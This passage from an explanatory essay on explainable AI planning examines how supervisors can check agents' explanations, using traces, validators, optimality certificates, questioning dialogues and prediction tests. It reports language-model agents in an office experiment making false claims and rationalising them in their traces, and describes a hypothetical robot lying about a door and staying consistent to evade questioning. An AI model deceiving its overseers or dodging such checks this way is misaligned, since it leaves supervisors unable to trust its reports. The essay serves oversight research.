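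Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage people to see the system as a mind, and that people will defer to a mind that seems to know more than they do. They would discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers at all. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and they accept that traces can make answers more accurate and help developers moderate them.

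A trace can be useful evidence without being a valid derivation. Kambhampati and colleagues used mazes to test whether the steps in a trace led logically to the answer. Someone investigating an office agent needs only some connection between what the trace contains and what the agent does. The experiment with George's appointment provides one, because agents named Bob as the real reason in the 14 traces, and agents stopped using the appointment as an excuse when the researchers removed the wish to avoid Bob. According to the discussion in *Trilemma*, observers can also predict the rest of a run much better if they attribute a goal to the agent halfway through.

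Some AI researchers have also asked developers to keep traces readable so that people can monitor models for dangerous behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues find this ironic, because if traces were reliably meaningful, nobody would need to ask. They don't deny that some passages make sense, but they argue that this may be accidental and may disappear as developers train models harder on getting correct answers. People who want to monitor traces can accept that the opportunity may not last and still want to use it while it does.

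Much of the disagreement arises because a trace is more useful to some readers than to others. It gives little help to a supervisor deciding whether to accept a plan, since a wrong plan can come with a sensible trace. An investigator looking for deception can treat an admission in the trace as a lead and test it.

An investigator can't treat a trace that shows no sign of deceit as proof of honesty. Of the 41 agents that made false claims in the office, 21 never acknowledged in their traces that the claims were false, although they had read the facts that contradicted them. The other 20 did, but 18 of them then found reasons to dismiss the doubt before posting. One agent first noted in its trace that calling Carol strong for the review would contradict her own assessment, then played this down and concluded that "it's not a lie". A monitor that looked for a stated plan to deceive would miss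 most such cases.

The dispute also affects how to read the figure of 107. It includes misdirection by an open-weight agent only if the agent's trace showed that the stated reason wasn't the real one. A reader who gives traces no weight can't accept those 66 cases as they stand. But the 41 false claims don't depend on the traces, because they contradict records the agents had read.

### Language models that put a planner's answer into words

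A designer can combine the two kinds of system by using a language model as the interface to a planner. The planner chooses the plan and works out the explanation, while the language model translates the person's question for the planner and puts the answer into ordinary sentences. The agent then has a planning model again, and the search can keep its restriction on edits. In the pool example, the planner would return two statements, one about rubble on route A and one about rubble on route B, and the language model would turn them into a sentence for the supervisor.

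The language model can introduce errors before the planner does anything. If the supervisor asks "Why not the short way?" and the language model wrongly takes this to mean route E, the planner's answer will be correct for E but won't address the supervisor's question. The language model may also have to guess what the supervisor believes, as it does in the 2026 system for assistive robots. If it wrongly assumes that the supervisor knows about the rubble on B, the planner will mention only the rubble on A, and the supervisor will still wonder why the robot didn't take B.

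The language model can introduce other errors afterwards. Suppose it writes, "Rubble is blocking both routes behind door D." The supervisor may think that nobody can get through, when in the robot's model the rubble only adds 7 to the cost of each route. The language model might also say that the robot chose the pump room because it was safer, when the planner had compared only costs. If the supervisor asks whether the pump room is flooded, the language model can give a confident answer even if the planning model contains nothing about water.

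The office experiment includes mistakes of this kind. One agent read the board that showed who had claimed each task, and a minute later told its colleagues that Alice had claimed both tasks, although the board listed her for only one. Another agent wrote that Carol had booked a meeting with Bob, and used this to argue that she had first wanted to work with him. Bob had made the booking, and the agent had noted the confusion in its trace but continued without resolving it. Neither agent was speaking for a planner, but each had to put a record into words, as an agent explaining a plan does, and each made an error even though the record was accurate.

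In the maze experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues, the models could write what looked like the record of an A* search although no such search had taken place. A language model that is supposed to report a planner's work could likewise give a convincing account of the planner comparing routes when it had not done so. Connecting the language model to a real planner prevents this only if the model takes its account from the planner's actual output.

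## What a listener can check

A listener can test each part of a justification for a plan separately. The plan may not work, a better one may exist, the stated facts may be false, or the facts may be true but not the agent's reason. Programs can determine whether the plan works and whether a better one exists, but only for the planning model they are given. The lies in the pool example are about what that model should contain.

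### Whether the plan works

A plan validator is a program that goes through a plan one action at a time and checks whether it is valid under a given planning model. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe a validator they first wrote for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. They later used it in a space operations project, where it found flaws in plans written by people and suggested repairs.

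Validators can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, reported that the validator VAL accepted some faulty plans. They defined a valid plan in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their own validator follows the definition. The definition is 50 lines long, compared with 224 for the corresponding code in VAL, so it is easier for a person to read and check.

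In the pool example, a validator with the robot's model would confirm that route C leads to the pool at a cost of 8. With the supervisor's map, it would reject a plan to take route E, because the map shows an intact wall. But a validator doesn't search for other plans, so it can't show that C is the best route, and it wouldn't catch "There is no door D" or "Rubble is blocking door D".

### Whether a better plan exists

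To show that a plan is optimal, someone has to rule out every cheaper one. A planner can help by producing a certificate, which is a proof that a separate and simpler program can check. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, developed certificates for this purpose. For a plan of cost B, the certificate states a condition on the agent's situation and the cost it has spent so far. It also contains proofs of three things:

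1. The condition holds at the start, when the agent has spent nothing.
2. If the condition holds before an action, it also holds afterwards, with the cost of the action added.
3. The condition never holds when the agent has reached the goal for less than B.

The first two points mean that the condition holds in every situation the agent can reach. The third means that none of those situations offers a more efficient way to the goal.

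For route C, the condition could be "the robot is at the start, or it is at the pool and has spent at least 8". This condition is true at the start, and it remains true whichever route the robot takes, because the four routes cost 10, 12, 11 and 8 in the robot's model. It is false for a robot that has reached the pool at a cost below 8. The certificate therefore proves that C is optimal, and a person can check it without knowing how the planner found the route.

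Requiring a certificate can also expose an incomplete explanation. Suppose the robot reports only the rubble on A and says that C is now the best route. If the supervisor's map is updated with only that correction, the robot can't produce a valid certificate that C is best, because B has a lower cost of 5. Certificates help people who can't compare thousands of plans themselves, an ability the original theory assumed they had.

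Other certificates prove that a task has no solution, and could support a claim such as "No route avoids the pump room." *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) extends them to tasks in which actions take time and can overlap.

### A correct proof about the wrong building

In the building without rubble, route A costs 3 and the robot goes through the pump room only because an operator told it to. No certificate can show that C is optimal in the robot's own model. But the robot could supply a different model, in which door D doesn't exist and the wall is intact. C is the only route in that model, so the validator accepts the plan and the certificate passes all three tests. The supervisor has then approved a route that costs 5 more than necessary, even though both programs worked correctly.

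Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call a related problem the "trust gap". A certificate guarantees a solver's answer for the input the solver received, but that input may not match the problem the user described. They close this gap by also certifying the translation from the user's description into the solver's format. Wang and Abdulaziz similarly prove that their translation is correct.

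Neither method shows whether the original description is true. Van Caudenberg and colleagues give the example of two pigeons that each need their own hole. With only one hole, the problem has no solution. If the input also lists one of the pigeons as a hole, a solution exists, and a certificate could only confirm that it does.

Requiring a certificate still makes casual lying harder, because the robot has to commit to a complete model. If that model leaves out door D, anyone who later photographs the door can show that the model was wrong.

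### Comparing claims with other sources

To catch a false premise, the supervisor needs information that doesn't come from the robot. What they can catch depends on the source:

| What the robot says | The old map | A camera facing door D | Someone who walks route E |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no door D" | Contradicts it, but may be out of date | Exposes it | No help |
| "Rubble is blocking door D" | No help | Exposes it | No help |
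| "There is rubble on A and B", leaving out E | No help | No help | Finds the missing fact |
| "I chose C because of the rubble", when an operator had ordered it | No help | No help | No help |

In the last row the rubble is real, so inspecting the building can't reveal the problem. The robot's camera is also a poor check, because the same fault or program could affect both the picture and the explanation.

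Agents that work from documents can cite them, but a citation helps only if the document supports the claim. In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) asked six language models 90 popular programming questions that could be answered from three textbooks. A program split each answer into clauses and counted how many closely resembled something in the relevant textbook. When the models answered without the textbook, the median share of matching clauses was 0%. When they received passages from the book and instructions to give a page reference for every statement, the median was only 22–40%, depending on the model.

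The other clauses may still have been true, because a model can know correct things about Java that aren't in a particular textbook. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, were old by the time the study appeared. But a page number clearly didn't guarantee that the page contained the claim. Sovrano and Bacchelli raised the share by up to 63% by also searching the book for answers to questions a reader would probably ask next, though the improvement was small or uncertain for some models.

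A matching source may also be wrong itself. An agent that accurately cites the supervisor's old map will report that route A is clear.

### Asking further questions

The supervisor can also question the robot. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets people propose part of an alternative plan and ask why it wouldn't work. In its example, a fire chief wants to send both small and big engines, post on social media and speak to the press. The system looks for the fewest corrections to the chief's mental model that would show that no plan with all those actions can work. The chief has missed two facts in the system's model. The two kinds of engine can't go out together, and a social media post rules out speaking to the press separately, since reporters will pick up the news from the post. Either fact is enough to rule out the chief's plan, so the shortest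 explanation includes only one. The system can then suggest the nearest plan that works, or ask the chief which of the conflicting actions to drop.

RADAR-X rejects a person's plan only if it is impossible, because the person may have good reasons to prefer a plan with a higher cost. At the pool, the supervisor could test the robot's explanation by asking for a plan that uses door D. An honest system would provide one, at a cost of 10 if there is rubble. A robot that had said door D was not an option would have to contradict itself or repeat the lie.

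*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) describes a more structured exchange, in which a planner uses arguments to answer questions about each action, state and goal. The user can challenge the premises, and the explanation stands if the planning model supports none of the objections. However, the method assumes the user knows that the starting state is true. The one fact that matters here, the existence of door D, is part of the starting state, so the supervisor couldn't challenge it.

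*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue in which the person can make broader challenges and the agent doesn't need to know the person's mental model beforehand. The person asks about a decision and the agent gives an argument for it. Either side can then refute the other's argument with one that contradicts it, or say that they understand. A public record keeps everything they say.

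A supervisor can use the record of the robot's statements to catch inconsistent lies. If the robot denies in the morning that door D exists and mentions rubble behind it in the afternoon, the supervisor can compare the two statements and see the contradiction. The robot can avoid such contradictions by answering every question from the same false model. That model is an ordinary planning model with one entry missing, so answers based on it will be consistent however many questions the supervisor asks.

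The dialogue ends when the supervisor says they understand, whether or not they agree. Vasileiou and colleagues designed it to convey the agent's view of a decision, so a successful dialogue is no evidence that the view is correct. To test the view, the supervisor has to ask questions whose answers they can check elsewhere. For example, they could ask what the robot sees where the map shows a door, then compare the answer with a photograph.

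### Rejecting part of an explanation

RADAR, the decision-support system that RADAR-X extends, lets the user reject individual statements. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a commander is planning the response to a fire in Tempe, Arizona, and asks why RADAR's plan keeps notifying the fire chief. The system replies that someone must alert the chief before deploying big engines and before deploying rescuers. The commander accepts the rule about rescuers but rejects the one about engines. RADAR corrects its model and makes a new plan, which needs no explanation because its model and the commander's no longer differ in any way that affects the plan.

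A supervisor with this power could reject "There is no door D". If the rubble is real, the robot can justify route C by reporting it. If there is no rubble, the robot must take route A or tell another lie, such as that there is rubble at the door. Rejecting one false statement doesn't prevent another, but it makes approval harder to get and gives the supervisor more claims to check.

Users who can reject an agent's statements still need to know enough to judge them. RADAR is for experts who know the task in detail but may be too overloaded to plan it. If the pool supervisor wrongly rejects the report of rubble on A, the robot will take A at a cost of 10 instead of C at a cost of 8. Users also can't reject a fact that the robot left out, such as the rubble on E.

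When several people share a system, they may also lack access to parts of an explanation. A version of RADAR for teams hides other users' private information from each person and leaves out what that person already knows, so each user can object only to the parts they see.

### Predicting what the agent will do next

Suppose the robot says there is no door D. If a crew clears route A overnight and the robot takes that route through door D the next day, the supervisor knows that the statement was false, although the robot may have discovered the door since making it. To keep a lie from being exposed this way, the robot would have to keep using route C, at an extra cost of 5 per trip.

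A listener can use predictions to test reasons as well as facts. If the robot chose C because of the rubble, as it says, it should change its route once all the rubble is gone. If it still goes through the pump room, something else must also be influencing its choice. *Trilemma* used the same kind of test, removing Alice's wish to avoid Bob and finding that her agent stopped treating the appointment as fixed. Behaviour that fits expectations proves little, because honest and deceptive robots can act alike. The supervisor needs a situation in which the stated reason and other possible reasons would lead to different actions.

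Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used prediction to measure how well language models explain their own decisions. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model saw the case and the answer, then predicted what the first would say about a similar case that differed in at most two details. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers calculated the gain as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

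- gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6/20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the tested models, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Average gains by subject ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

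Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results support using explanations as evidence about a model's behaviour in general, but they are less helpful for judging a single important decision. Some explanations could still be badly wrong despite an average gain of 30%. The models also had no clear reason to hide anything. An agent with a secret aim could explain thousands of routine decisions accurately and lie about the few that mattered. Finally, the questions had yes-or-no answers, whereas an agent's plan can differ from a prediction in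 many ways.

### Planners and language models

A symbolic planner allows a more direct check, because its planning model is a list of statements that people can read. An auditor can look up each thing the robot said. "There is no door D" fails the check because door D is on the list, and the claim about rubble at door D fails because the rubble isn't. The auditor is applying the same restriction on edits that an honest search uses, but from outside the robot. The auditor can also list the remaining differences between the robot's model and the supervisor's map, which would reveal the missing facts about route E and the wall.

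An auditor can test the reason for the plan by running the planner again on the robot's model. For the building without rubble, the planner would return route A. The auditor would then know that something other than the planner's ranking of the routes determined the robot's choice, and could look for the operator's instruction.

The check works only if the auditor has the model the robot actually used, preferably copied from its records at the time of the decision. It compares the robot's words only with its beliefs, so it won't reveal a mistake caused by a faulty camera. A supervisor on the radio during a rescue is unlikely to have the model or the time to study it.

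Even specialists can struggle to find an error in a large planning model. Sreedharan and colleagues describe D3WA+, a tool for people who design chatbots with a planner. When the planner finds no solution, D3WA+ looks for the smallest set of facts that still makes the task impossible, so the designer has less to search through.

Language models have no such list of statements to inspect, and the documents an agent has read don't record why it chose one action over another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model can't report its reasons either, because it produces an explanation by the same process as an answer and has no access to a record of that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

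They also criticise the usual tests, in which researchers alter a question and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. A model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer when a comma is removed. It may also rely on information from its training and give the same answer after researchers remove the words that supposedly mattered. Artificial test cases can contain patterns that the model exploits.

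Mayne and colleagues addressed some of these objections. They used test cases from real datasets instead of artificial edits, and they estimated how much random variation limited the results for two models. For one of these, Qwen3-32B, perfect knowledge of the model's most likely answers would have given a gain of 78%, while its explanations gave 36%. Randomness therefore accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

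They also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements did. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, contrary to the strongest form of the objection. But the difference is small, and most of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied.

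Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate, not as a report of how the model reached its answer. A doctor could use an explanation to find evidence for and against a diagnosis, provided the doctor can judge that evidence. This works less well for a supervisor who has no independent information about the building. "There is no door D" is a good argument for route C if it is true, but the supervisor can't check whether it is.

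### What checking costs

People ask for explanations partly to avoid redoing the planner's work, so a check that takes as long as planning would defeat that purpose. Validating a plan is fast because the program only has to follow it from start to finish. Optimality certificates take more computation. For a common planning method called A*, Dold and colleagues show that producing one multiplies the running time by no more than a constant factor, provided that the estimates that guide its search can be certified just as efficiently. Checking time grows at a manageable rate with the certificate's size, but the certificate may be huge. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) explains that short certificates can't exist for all classical planning problems unless NP and PSPACE, two classes of problems that most computer scientists consider different, are the same. In the worst case, checking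 a certificate can take as long as solving the problem.

A computer does most of that work, though, and the explanation is supposed to save the supervisor's time. With a certificate, a program can compare the routes while the supervisor concentrates on the facts, such as the two reports of rubble in an honest explanation.

Those two facts may still take a lot of work to confirm. Someone might have to walk down both routes, and on the supervisor's map, checking could save at most 5 on this trip, the difference between A and C. A quick look is easier to justify. If inspecting door D and the corridors behind it takes 1 on the same scale, the inspection is worthwhile for this trip alone when the chance that the robot is hiding a clear route A is above 20%. The threshold is lower if other people will also rely on what the robot said.

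A supervisor who deals with the same robot many times can catch it lying without checking every explanation. Suppose the robot lies in ten of 100 explanations, and the supervisor thoroughly checks about one in five, chosen at random. The chance of missing all ten lies is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This works only if the robot can't predict which explanations the supervisor will check, and if the supervisor keeps checking after a long run of true explanations. In the trust-aware planning experiment, however, participants watched their robot less as their trust in it grew.
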